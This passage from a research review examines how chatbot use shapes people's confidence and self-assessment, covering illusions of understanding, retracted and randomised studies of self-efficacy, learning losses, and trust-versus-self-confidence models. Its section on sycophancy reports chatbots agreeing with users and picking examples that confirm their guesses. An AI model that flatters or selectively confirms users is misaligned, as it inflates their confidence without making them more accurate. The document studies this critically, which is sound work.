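| Chatbot that made users explain | 4.32 | 2.36 |

When both scales are converted to run from 0% to 100%, the ordinary group rated their understanding at 91% but were graded at 63%, a gap of 28 points. Those who had to explain rated theirs at 83% and were graded at 79%, a gap of 4 points. That fits what Rozenblit and Keil found, but the conversion is rough, because people can feel they understand an idea well without expecting full marks for explaining it. The groups were also small, and the difference in their grades could be due to chance (p = 0.073). Everyone used some kind of chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether people who learned from a textbook would have felt less sure.

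Explanations can also make people more aware of what they don't know. In *Better Together?* (2024), novices who read explanations of an AI system realised there was more to understand than they had thought. They then judged their understanding by a stricter standard, although the researchers thought it had improved. The paper also cites earlier work in which very detailed explanations raised people's measured understanding but lowered their own rating of it. An answer that looks complete is therefore more likely to create an illusion of understanding than one that shows how much it leaves out.

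Messeri and Crockett extended the argument to science in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They warn that AI could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". For example, a researcher whose AI model predicts protein structures well may think she understands why proteins fold as they do. Messeri and Crockett also describe two related illusions. Scientists may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can test, and they may think AI has no point of view when it reflects its data and the choices of the people who made it. The article draws on research in psychology, anthropology and philosophy, but reports no experiment on whether scientists who use AI overrate their understanding.

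### A chatbot that agrees

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and praise their ideas, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This removes another source of doubt, since a colleague who read the analyst's draft might have objected to something.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly well. In their model, a person has a guess about how something works, tells the chatbot, and gets back an example. They update their belief by Bayes' rule:

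new belief in a rule ∝ old belief × chance of seeing this example if the rule is true

Suppose a person is trying to find the rule that produces sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. Suppose also that only two rules are possible. Ten sets fit "even numbers going up by two", and 100 sets, including those ten, fit "any even numbers". She thinks the rules are equally likely and guesses the narrow one. The chatbot replies with 8-10-12, which fits her guess.

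That set had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one. Her belief in the narrow rule therefore rises from 50% to 91%, and a second example of the same kind raises it to 99%. But if the broad rule is true and the chatbot had drawn examples from it at random, nine in ten would have disproved her guess.

Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the true rule produced the example, when her own guess did. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over everyone's guesses, such examples leave belief in each rule unchanged. The group therefore gets no closer to the truth, even though each person becomes more confident.

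The researchers tested the idea with 557 people, who played three rounds of this number game with GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples.

| How the chatbot chose examples | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
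| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot raised confidence only a little, about as much as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Random examples, unlike the ordinary chatbot's, greatly reduced people's confidence in wrong guesses. The size of this gap is somewhat uncertain, because 16% of people who saw random examples never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

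The choice of examples caused the problem, and praise doesn't seem to have contributed. Batista and Griffiths told another version of the chatbot to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel clever, and 11.8% of its users found the rule, no fewer than with the ordinary chatbot. A chatbot could choose the same examples while keeping a neutral tone.

Other experiments have studied flattery in conversations about people's own lives and opinions. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), some people read about a conflict in which most outsiders thought the person was in the wrong, and others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic response rated themselves as more in the right than those who got a non-sycophantic one, by an estimated 2.07 points on the rating scale for the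 written conflicts and 1.03 for the real ones. According to Batista and Griffiths, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that short conversations with a sycophantic AI made people more certain of their attitudes, and that people rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards.

These results show that flattery can raise people's certainty, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots because researchers often instruct the chatbot to flatter. The most extreme version in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), for instance, is instructed never to say that the user is wrong. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a critical one and had no group without AI, so part of the difference may be that criticism made people less sure. They also note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect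 of standard models on people's political attitudes.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment included a comparison without AI. They gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger, and how much tax someone owes. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

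On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the way people were already leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than people who hadn't. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. A version instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning brought them together less, but still didn't push them apart. People also found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

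After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people became more confident that they had made the best decision. On questions with a right answer, they also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. Questions of preference, such as how much to give a stranger, have no right answer to check that confidence against.

In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, the chatbot gave people only examples, nearly all of which fitted their guesses. In Conlon and Schwardmann's, it agreed with people but also gave them facts and some opposing arguments. Batista and Griffiths assume that people treat a chatbot's examples as independent evidence, while Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect it to agree with them and discount what it says accordingly. In support, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from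 their initial leaning than those who used it less. But people can only discount a bias they know about, and someone playing a number game has little reason to suspect that the examples are biased.

### When effortless work seems worth less

Effort can also have the opposite effect, making work seem better. In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) told people that a poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on a poem. Those told 18 hours thought the poem was better. Effort mattered more when quality was hard to judge, as it often is with a market report.

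By this reasoning, the analyst should think less of a report that took her two minutes than of one that took her a week, and she may also feel that the quicker one is less her own. Cheatle and Banks found that people became underconfident when they handed over both memory and judgement. That would fit this reasoning, though the participants may have had other reasons to doubt the result.

The two effects may both occur because people are judging different things. The ease of getting a figure may reassure the analyst that it is right, but when she considers how good the report is or how much credit she deserves, she may think of how little she did. She could then be sure that the report is correct and still not be proud of it. This is only a guess, since the poem experiment was about other people's work and did not involve AI. To test it, researchers would have to ask people to rate the same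 piece of AI-assisted work for both correctness and quality.

### How much of this research involves AI?

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers on the subject, only 21 of them about AI. Most of those 21 relied on self-reports, and they rarely cited the older research on other technologies. The main searches ended in August 2025, so the count misses many recent experiments.

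Experiments with language models have directly tested length, stated confidence and agreement, with clear results for the first two and conflicting results for agreement. The simplest explanation, that people become overconfident because they didn't have to struggle, has had much less testing. When people work harder in these experiments, they usually also see different information or reach a different answer, so it is hard to tell whether the effort itself changed their confidence. Bi and colleagues came close to isolating effort by asking students to keep thinking while they searched, but the students used a search engine, not a chatbot. A similar experiment with a chatbot would have half the participants attempt the problem first, then give everyone the same finished answer. If the lack of struggle contributes to overconfidence, those who attempted the problem should be less confident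 in the answer when it is wrong.

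## What does reliance do to people's view of what they can do alone?

In one randomised experiment, people who copied an AI's text felt about 10% less able to do such work alone. In another, students who had practised mathematics with a chatbot did 17% worse on an exam without it, and didn't notice. So relying on AI can make people doubt themselves or leave them unaware of what they have failed to learn. Few researchers have measured people's unaided performance and their opinion of it together, so it is mostly unclear whether the doubt is justified.

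### A retracted study of self-doubt

One study of self-doubt among AI users no longer counts as evidence. In April 2026, *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, a journal of the American Psychological Association, published Sarah Baldeo's study of 1,923 working adults. According to AfroTech, Baldeo recruited them through professional networks, online forums and LinkedIn, and had them use AI for tasks such as prioritising competing projects. Baldeo claimed that people who accepted the AI's suggestions with little revision were less confident in their own reasoning than people who revised them more. The association issued a press release, and *Time* and *Futurism* covered the study.

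The journal has since retracted the paper because Baldeo refused to share the data with the editors, according to Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026). Retraction Watch's earlier article, *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*, describes concerns that three researchers at the University of Bern raised soon after publication. Some results looked mathematically impossible, the bars in one chart didn't match their labels, and about 600 participants were supposedly senior leaders or executives, who are very hard to recruit. Other critics found that the paper cited an article that doesn't exist. Baldeo said a rendering error caused the chart mismatch, supplied a different reference, and showed the journal that a Canadian ethics board had approved the study.

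In one of the press releases, ID Quotient (2026), a consulting firm that Baldeo founded and runs, said that 58% of participants agreed that "AI did most of the thinking". The journal's editors couldn't verify that figure without the data, so it isn't reliable enough to quote as a finding.

The paper's main claim may still be true despite the retraction. But even with sound data, the study could only have found a correlation. People who already doubt their own reasoning may be the ones who accept whatever the AI suggests.

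### Copying the answer or working on it

A randomised experiment gives better evidence for a similar claim. In *Relying on AI at work reduces self-efficacy, ownership, and meaning*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave 269 people writing tasks that suited their occupations. One group wrote without AI, a second copied and pasted the AI's text, and a third wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it. The researchers then asked about participants' self-efficacy (belief in their own ability), which here meant their confidence that they could do the work without AI.

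HR Dive reports that people who copied AI text felt 20% less ownership of the text than people who wrote unaided. Their self-efficacy and their sense that the work was meaningful were each 10% lower. Yet they enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result. People who wrote a draft first largely avoided the harm.

This resembles the example of the analyst, who thinks well of her report and poorly of her own ability. It appeared in an experiment that took only 20 to 30 minutes, according to Penn State, where some of the researchers work. People don't lose the ability to write in that time, so copying must have changed their opinion of their ability rather than the ability itself.

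Part of the difference may come from the group without AI, since people who have just finished a piece of writing may feel more capable than usual. The participants who copied were also told to do so, and someone who chooses to let a chatbot write a routine email may not feel less capable afterwards.

*Delegating Before Learning* (2026), a paper on students' emails and other professional writing, offers an explanation. People gain confidence mainly by succeeding at something themselves. If a student's AI-written email gets a warm reply, she learns that the AI writes good emails and becomes more confident in using it, but she learns nothing about how well she writes herself.

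That explains why success with AI might not raise self-confidence, but not why copying would lower it. Perhaps people compare the AI's text with what they would have written and decide theirs would have been worse. If so, copying better text should lower self-confidence more, which researchers could test by varying the quality of the AI's text.

A very small study suggests that active use of AI isn't always good for self-confidence either. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) measured people's confidence in their writing twice.

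| Help from AI | Average change in writing self-efficacy |
|---|---|
| None | +1.3 |
| With ideas | +11.1 |
| With sentences | −5.7 |
| With everything | +0.5 |

People who had AI help with everything were about as confident as before. Average confidence fell only in the group that wrote its own text and got AI help with its sentences, and all five people in that group lost some. People may find it more discouraging to have AI correct their sentences than to have it write them. Confidence rose among people who got help with ideas, but much of the increase came from one participant. The groups were too small for any of these averages to be reliable, but the results are a reason not to assume that people feel more confident the more they do themselves.

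Students' own accounts fit the larger experiment better. In *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*, students who had handed work over to AI said they had less control over the reasoning and knew the content less well. Those who set the goals, evaluated the AI's output and rewrote it in their own voice still felt the work was theirs. They could also explain it, so their sense of ownership had some basis.

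Some research seems to contradict this, because it measures another kind of confidence. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) describes a study in which university students who used AI often felt more confident and efficient during academic tasks, but also became more dependent on it. The paper calls this effect on self-efficacy paradoxical, but it isn't if the students felt confident about working with AI, which is a poor guide to how they would feel without it.

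### Do unsure people simply use AI more?

If people who doubt themselves turn to AI more often, surveys will link AI use to self-doubt even if AI has no effect on anyone's confidence. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* cites recent studies in which people with lower self-efficacy were more likely to come to rely on AI for decisions, emotional support and academic problems. But it also cites a study in which people with better academic performance relied on AI more, so reliance isn't limited to people who are struggling.

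Writers disagree about whether relying on AI lowers people's confidence or lower confidence leads people to rely on AI. Petrova (2026), in *How the use of artificial intelligence harms college students' ability to learn*, describes a survey in which college students who relied on AI's answers without reflecting on them had lower academic self-confidence, and presents the habit as the cause. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* instead treats the loss of self-efficacy as a step towards dependency. A survey taken at a single point in time can't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

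The same problem affects a survey that researchers often cite. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on critical thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI-assisted tasks from 319 knowledge workers, or about three each. As Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, explain, the survey distinguished three kinds of confidence:

| Confidence in | Critical thinking that workers reported when this was higher |
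|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | Less |
| One's own ability to do the task without AI | More |
| One's own ability to evaluate the AI's output | More |

Workers' general trust in AI made no significant difference, so their view of the AI on the specific task seems to have mattered more. According to *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), workers also said their thinking had shifted away from doing the original work and towards checking information, combining the AI's responses and overseeing the task.

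This survey doesn't show that AI erodes self-confidence, because it asked people how confident they were but not whether that had changed. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a summary of a research workshop, cites the survey for the reverse idea, that people may stop thinking critically when they lack confidence in a subject. Thinking hard about an AI's answer may also make people feel more capable. And since the workers rated their own critical thinking, those with a high opinion of themselves may have given themselves high ratings for everything.

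Confident people can stop thinking too. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less need to understand their coursework. The link was stronger among students who were confident with computers, comfortable with risk and keen on technology. Experience with AI didn't protect them. This counts against the idea that passive use is mainly a habit of people who doubt themselves. It doesn't contradict the workers' survey, since a student can be confident with computers but unsure about chemistry.

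The experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues avoids the problem because the researchers decided who copied. So copying can lower people's self-confidence, at least briefly. People who are unsure of themselves may also use AI more, and the two effects could reinforce each other.

Few studies have followed people for months to see whether a fall in self-confidence comes before or after heavier use of AI. Researchers would need such studies to find out how much each effect matters in ordinary life.

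### Students who did worse and didn't notice

The best-known evidence that people can learn less without noticing comes from a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly divided about 1,000 students into three groups for mathematics practice. One group practised without AI, one used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot that would give them the answers, and one used a version that acted as a tutor and gave hints. All three groups then sat an exam without AI.

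Dolan (2026) recounts in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* that students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% lower on the exam. Students with the tutor did about as well on the exam as those without AI.

Bastani and colleagues also asked students how they thought they had done. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think it had made them do worse on the exam or learn less. Those who had used the tutor thought it had improved their performance, although it hadn't. Both groups had too favourable a view of how practising with AI had affected them. This is one of the few experiments to measure both unaided performance and people's opinion of it.

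Their mistake is easy to understand. Suppose a student would have scored 50 on the exam after practising alone, but scored about 42 after practising with the chatbot. She finds some questions hard, but she might have expected that anyway. To notice that she lost about eight points, she would need to know how she would have done if she had practised alone.

These students learned less than the other group during the same lessons, but they did not necessarily lose any skill they already had.

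Dolan describes other experiments, by Melumad and Yun, in which thousands of participants learned about a topic from either chatbot summaries or an ordinary web search. Even when both groups received the same facts, those who read the summaries said they had put in less effort and felt less ownership of what they had learned. They also wrote shorter, less factual advice on the topic, which readers found less helpful. The participants who used summaries noticed that they had done less work, but they may not have known how much less they had understood.

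### A month of checking the news with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month to see whether talking to a chatbot would teach them to recognise fake news. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

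| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with just before | +21 points |
| Alone just after using the chatbot, last session compared with first | −15 points |
| Alone before using the chatbot, last session compared with first | −7 points |

The 15-point drop compares two measurements that the researchers took immediately after people had used the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline from before the study started. People's accuracy at the start of each session is a better guide to lasting skill, because they had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. That accuracy fell by only 7 points, with a confidence interval from a 15-point drop to a 2-point rise, so the study doesn't establish a lasting decline in skill.

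Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger drop came partly from short-term dependence or tiredness. The chatbot may also have encouraged people to relax. When selecting the material, the researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged, so participants received unusually reliable advice.

The drop came almost entirely from fake items. The researchers estimate that accuracy on these fell by about 26 points over the month, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. People seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, at least in the minutes after using the chatbot. If they had only become more willing to believe everything, they should have got more of the real items right.

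However, the study had no group that worked without AI throughout. The sessions used different items, chosen from only 49, so the fakes in the last session may have been harder to spot, and a control group would have shown whether they were.

The evidence that people didn't notice the decline is weaker still. It comes from open-ended questions about whether the AI had taught them to identify false information. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as "progressive learners", who doubted this at first but came to believe it. MIT News reports that about a quarter of participants felt they were improving "even as their performance declined". But that decline is an average across all 67 participants, and the researchers give no separate figure for the 18, so some of them may have improved.

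The categories are also loose, since Rani and colleagues use the same remarks from one participant to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence. By the last session, this participant had noticed having stopped doing the work, saying that the chatbot had done the checking and that they had been "fairly passive".

The researchers could have tested this more directly, because they asked people to rate their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 100. If confidence in unaided judgements held steady while accuracy fell, that would mean people hadn't noticed the drop. But the analysis of how unaided performance changed over the month covers only accuracy.

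### When the AI suddenly disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that took AI away much sooner. US adults solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with GPT-5 and some without. For the fraction problems, the AI already had the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes, the participants using GPT-5 lost access to it without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve. They could skip any problem.

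| Experiment | Solved alone after using AI | Solved by those who never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by those who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with AI could pass that test by copying, so the researchers removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it.

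A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the two groups started out equally able, about a quarter of the people left in the AI group would have failed the test on their own. If those people solved 10% of the final problems, the rest of the group must have solved about 72%, close to the 74% solved by people without AI.

Liu and colleagues pointed out the flaw and fixed it in the second experiment by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 6 points, or about a fifth of a problem on a three-problem test, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The effect on performance is probably real, since it also appeared in the reading experiment, but the second experiment gives a better estimate of its size for fractions than the first.

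How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had it, and those who had it but didn't use it solved 89%. All these groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted to finish the study quickly would probably have copied more answers and tried less on the final problems even if using the AI had no effect on them.

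It is also unclear whether anyone lost skill. People without AI had just worked through 11 fraction problems by themselves and saw the right answer whenever they made a mistake, so they had more practice than people who copied. Those who copied may have been no worse at fractions than when they arrived, while the others had improved.

In all three experiments, the extra skipping was about half as large as the shortfall in right answers, so it can explain at most about half of it. Nobody earned more for solving more problems, which made it easy to give up. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* describes a similar loss of motivation in a separate study of more than 3,500 people, who did better work with AI but were less motivated and more bored when they moved on to other tasks without it.

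Liu and colleagues measured whether people solved or skipped problems, but not how capable they felt. Someone may skip a problem because they doubt they can solve it or because they don't want to make the effort. The researchers interpret skipping as a lack of persistence and suggest two causes. One is that after seeing an AI finish tasks in seconds, people may find their own work unusually laborious, which makes the AI more tempting next time. The other is that people may miss the chance to find out what they can do, which they learn partly by struggling through problems.

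The second idea would explain why people could rate their unaided ability too high or too low, since someone who never works alone gets no feedback on it. The experiments don't test this, but researchers could by asking people to predict how many of the last three problems they would solve.

### Doubting oneself and not noticing a loss

The experiments on self-doubt and on unnoticed loss asked people different questions:

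| Study | Performance alone | People's view of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, Yin and colleagues | – | 10% less confident of working alone after copying |
| Bastani and colleagues | 17% worse after practising with an ordinary chatbot | Didn't think they had done worse |
| Rani and colleagues | 15 points worse just after using AI, no clear change before it | About a quarter came to feel that the AI had taught them |
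| Liu and colleagues | 6 to 17 points worse | – |

The people who doubted themselves had just copied a piece of writing, and the researchers asked whether they could do such work without AI. Bastani and colleagues asked students how an exam had gone just after they had sat it by themselves. Copying a good text that someone else wrote gives people nothing to judge their own ability by, but the students had the exam to go by and may have felt reassured that they could answer some of the questions.

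Copying from AI may both lower people's confidence in themselves and reduce how much they learn. Copying lowered self-confidence in the writing experiment, and the students who could get complete answers did worse in the mathematics exam. If this holds more widely, people who copy a lot have some reason to doubt themselves. But no one has shown that the people who doubt themselves most have learned least.

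Someone can also lose confidence in her own ability and still overestimate it, if her skill has fallen further. Suppose the analyst could once write a report on her own that would score 65, and knew it. After a year of handing in the chatbot's reports, she thinks she would score 55 alone, but she would actually score 50. Her confidence has fallen by 10 points and her skill by 15. Researchers who surveyed her would see that she had lost confidence, but they would have to test her to see that she still overestimated herself.

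If her skill had stayed at 65, the same fall in confidence would have been a mistake, and it might have led her to give up work she could do well. To tell these cases apart, researchers need both her prediction and her score on the same unaided task.

Researchers who have compared people's estimates of their performance with their actual performance haven't always found overconfidence. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* and *Designing Against Deskilling*, people underestimated their test scores with or without AI, whereas students in Bi and colleagues' study overestimated themselves after using a search engine.

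These studies measured people after a few sessions at most, but the people most likely to have lost skill are those who have used AI for years in work they once did themselves. Rani and colleagues cite an observational study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool, though something else may also have changed. In the review that Dolan summarises, Cash and colleagues argue that people who stop practising are likely to lose specific skills, but that basic abilities such as working memory should not decline. They consider it an open question how long-term use affects people's knowledge of their own minds.

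## How does trust in AI come to exceed trust in oneself?

People can come to trust an AI more than themselves by thinking better of the AI or by thinking worse of themselves. In two recent studies that measured both opinions, using AI raised people's opinion of it but barely changed their average opinion of their own ability. Relying on AI may also make people quicker to rely on it next time, creating a loop. There is reasonable evidence for some steps of this loop, but nobody has observed the whole loop.

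### Trust minus self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, studied how people choose between relying on a machine and doing the work themselves. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, which they could leave on or replace with manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four of these experiments. Lee introduced faults and tracked how much operators trusted the controllers, how confident they were in running the plant by hand, and whether they chose automatic or manual control.

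Operators tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. In simplified form, Lee's model of their choices is:

use of automation now = a × recent use + b × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

The part in brackets is the trust gap, and b is how strongly people respond to it. The model also includes recent use, because people tend to keep doing what they were already doing, and a personal bias, because some people like automation more than others. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. That is a very good fit, but it doesn't show that the trust gap mattered most, because habit and a general liking for automation would predict much of the operators' behaviour anyway.

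Lee also found that a fault affected trust over several trials, and that operators checked controllers more often when they distrusted them. So people may be slower to notice when a machine they trust goes wrong.

Either term in the brackets can change the gap. The analyst who thinks the chatbot would earn 80 and she would earn 55 has a trust gap of 25 points. The gap grows to 35 if the chatbot improves and she now gives it 90, or if the chatbot stays the same but a harsh review leaves her thinking she would earn only 45. According to the model, she would hand over the same amount of extra work in both cases. Her employer could see that she was using the chatbot more, but not which change had caused it.

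### A worked example with the logic problems

Fernandes and colleagues asked participants in their first study to estimate both scores, before and after they solved the 20 logic problems with ChatGPT.

| Average out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate afterwards | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |
| Participants alone | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (earlier sample without AI) |
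| Trust gap | 4.90 | 6.13 | 4.20 (actual difference) |

Participants were right that ChatGPT would outscore them, but afterwards they put the gap at about six points, when it was actually about four. The actual gap is a rough figure because the unaided score comes from other people. Participants seem to have overestimated the gap because they overrated ChatGPT by about four points and themselves by only about two.

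The impossible entries above 20 distort the later estimate of ChatGPT's score. The standard deviation of the answers was 8.65, but it could have been at most √(2.26 × 17.74), or about 6.3, if every answer had been between 0 and 20.

The pattern doesn't depend on those entries. Among the 81 participants who scored exactly 14 or 16, the estimates have a normal spread. Their average trust gap was 4.6 points before the test and 5.9 afterwards, still larger than the actual difference.

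Almost all of that growth came from a higher opinion of ChatGPT, as participants' estimates of what they could do alone hardly changed. They also rated ChatGPT's reasoning above that of 70% of other AI systems before the test and 76% afterwards, on a scale that did not allow impossible answers. An hour or less with ChatGPT seems to have increased their trust in it without reducing their confidence in themselves.

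### Does the trust gap predict who uses AI?

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) tested the idea on event planning, a kind of task people now give to chatbots. The researchers asked 200 US adults to plan four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's from 1 to 7. They could then ask for advice that the researchers had generated with GPT-4, and did so for 81% of the events.

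People whose confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher had about five times the odds of asking for advice, while those whose self-confidence was one standard deviation higher had about a fifth of the odds. These effects are almost equal and opposite, as they would be if people were subtracting their self-confidence from their confidence in the AI. Both ratings also predicted, more weakly, how closely people's plans resembled the advice they received.

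People can use a machine even when they trust it less than they trust themselves. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, had 155 students dispatch trucks as they filled up while also matching package codes. The students could switch on an alert that signalled when to dispatch a truck and was right 86% of the time. On average, they rated their self-confidence about one point higher than their trust in the alert, on a ten-point scale, yet they switched it on more than half of the time. Self-confidence exceeded trust by the most among students who never used the alert, and by the least among those who always used it.

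So the gap between trust and self-confidence seems to influence how readily people use automation, but they don't switch to it as soon as their trust is higher. An alert that saves effort may be worth having even if a person could do slightly better without it. However, Patton asked for the ratings after students had made their choice, and some may have adjusted their answers to justify it.

The students' self-confidence was also a poor guide to how much help they needed. They dispatched 63% of trucks on time when the package codes were easy to match and 57% when they were hard, but felt about equally confident. Patton also cites a route-planning experiment by de Vries and colleagues, in which people who did badly by hand were no more likely to use an automatic aid. People act on their own estimate of their ability, which may have little to do with how well they perform.

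Other experiments don't fit the model. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort out faulty products, a task designed so that a typical person would get about 80% right. Half of the students had help from an alarm that was right 90% of the time, and the other half from one that was right 70% of the time.

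In Wiczorek and Meyer's study, students relied too little on an alarm that was better than they were at the task, and too much on one that was worse. Comparing the alarm with themselves should have led them to follow the better one and ignore the worse one. Students who trusted their alarm more relied on it more, but their confidence in themselves made no difference. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the task as teamwork and give the machine's advice some weight, whether or not it is better than they are.

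The difference may come from the choices people had. Lee's operators had to decide whether they or the machine would control each part of the plant, so they had to compare the two. Wiczorek and Meyer's students saw the alarm's signal on every decision and could give it as much weight as they liked. People use chatbots in both ways. The analyst who decides whether to write a report herself or have the chatbot do it has to make the same comparison as the operators, while someone who asks the chatbot to comment on a finished draft can give its advice some weight without ranking it above her own judgement.

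### A loop that could widen the gap

Each use of AI might also change the gap and so make the next use more likely. For the analyst, the loop would go like this:

1. She asks the chatbot for a report before she has any ideas of her own.
2. She never finds out what she would have written or how good it would have been.
3. Her manager likes the report, and she gives the chatbot the credit.
4. She trusts the chatbot more, or herself less, and turns to it sooner for the next report.

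There is direct evidence that an AI's answer can crowd out people's own ideas. In a second experiment with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues decided at random who would see AI advice for two of the four events. They had secretly removed three important steps from each piece of advice. Participants who saw it included 18% of the missing steps in their plans, while those who worked alone thought of 25%. The AI's plans were still useful. Those who saw them covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for the others. (The researchers used GPT-4 to mark the plans.)

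It is less clear whether people become less confident in themselves when they don't get to test their own ability. Patton cites an experiment by Moray and colleagues in which operators who started out working by hand felt more confident in themselves than those who started with automation.

Patton's own results go against this step. Students' trust gap did not depend on whether they first did the task by hand or with the alert. Those who began by hand then chose the alert more often, the opposite of what the loop would suggest. Perhaps trying the task without help showed them how useful the alert was.

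People seem to credit the AI. In a randomized comparison by Colombatto and colleagues, participants who saw advice were about a quarter of a standard deviation more confident in the AI than those who didn't.

The average effect of the advice on people's confidence in themselves was almost exactly zero, so the researchers' conclusion that advice raised self-confidence too is an oversimplification. Seeing the advice somewhat raised the self-confidence of people who began with little and somewhat lowered it for those who began with a lot. This would widen the trust gap for confident planners and might narrow it for unsure ones.

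In the first experiment, where people could choose whether to get advice, the pattern looked more like the loop. Those who asked for advice gained confidence mainly in the AI, while those who declined it gained confidence mainly in themselves. But the people who declined were already more confident planners, so the difference may be due to something about them rather than the lack of advice.

The last step is the least certain. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on short tasks, people who had just used AI were more likely to choose it again, so using AI can lead to more use within minutes. Colombatto and colleagues looked for a change in confidence that would explain this but didn't find one. In their second experiment, everyone planned the final event alone. Before starting, people who had seen advice on the two previous events were no less confident in themselves than the others, and not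 clearly more confident in the AI. The extra trust in the plan they had just written seems not to have carried over to the next one.

Two pieces of advice in one session may be too few to change anyone's view of their own ability. Some evidence suggests that heavier reliance can lower it, as copying an AI's text did in Lee, Yin and colleagues' experiment. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports the same underconfidence as Cheatle and Banks among people who handed over both memory and judgement, and describes underconfidence as a known cause of automation bias. If handing over work makes people underconfident, and underconfident people hand over more, each would reinforce the other. But these findings come from different people doing different tasks. To observe this cycle, researchers would have to follow the same people over many tasks and measure trust, self-confidence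 and reliance each time.

### Borrowing the AI's confidence

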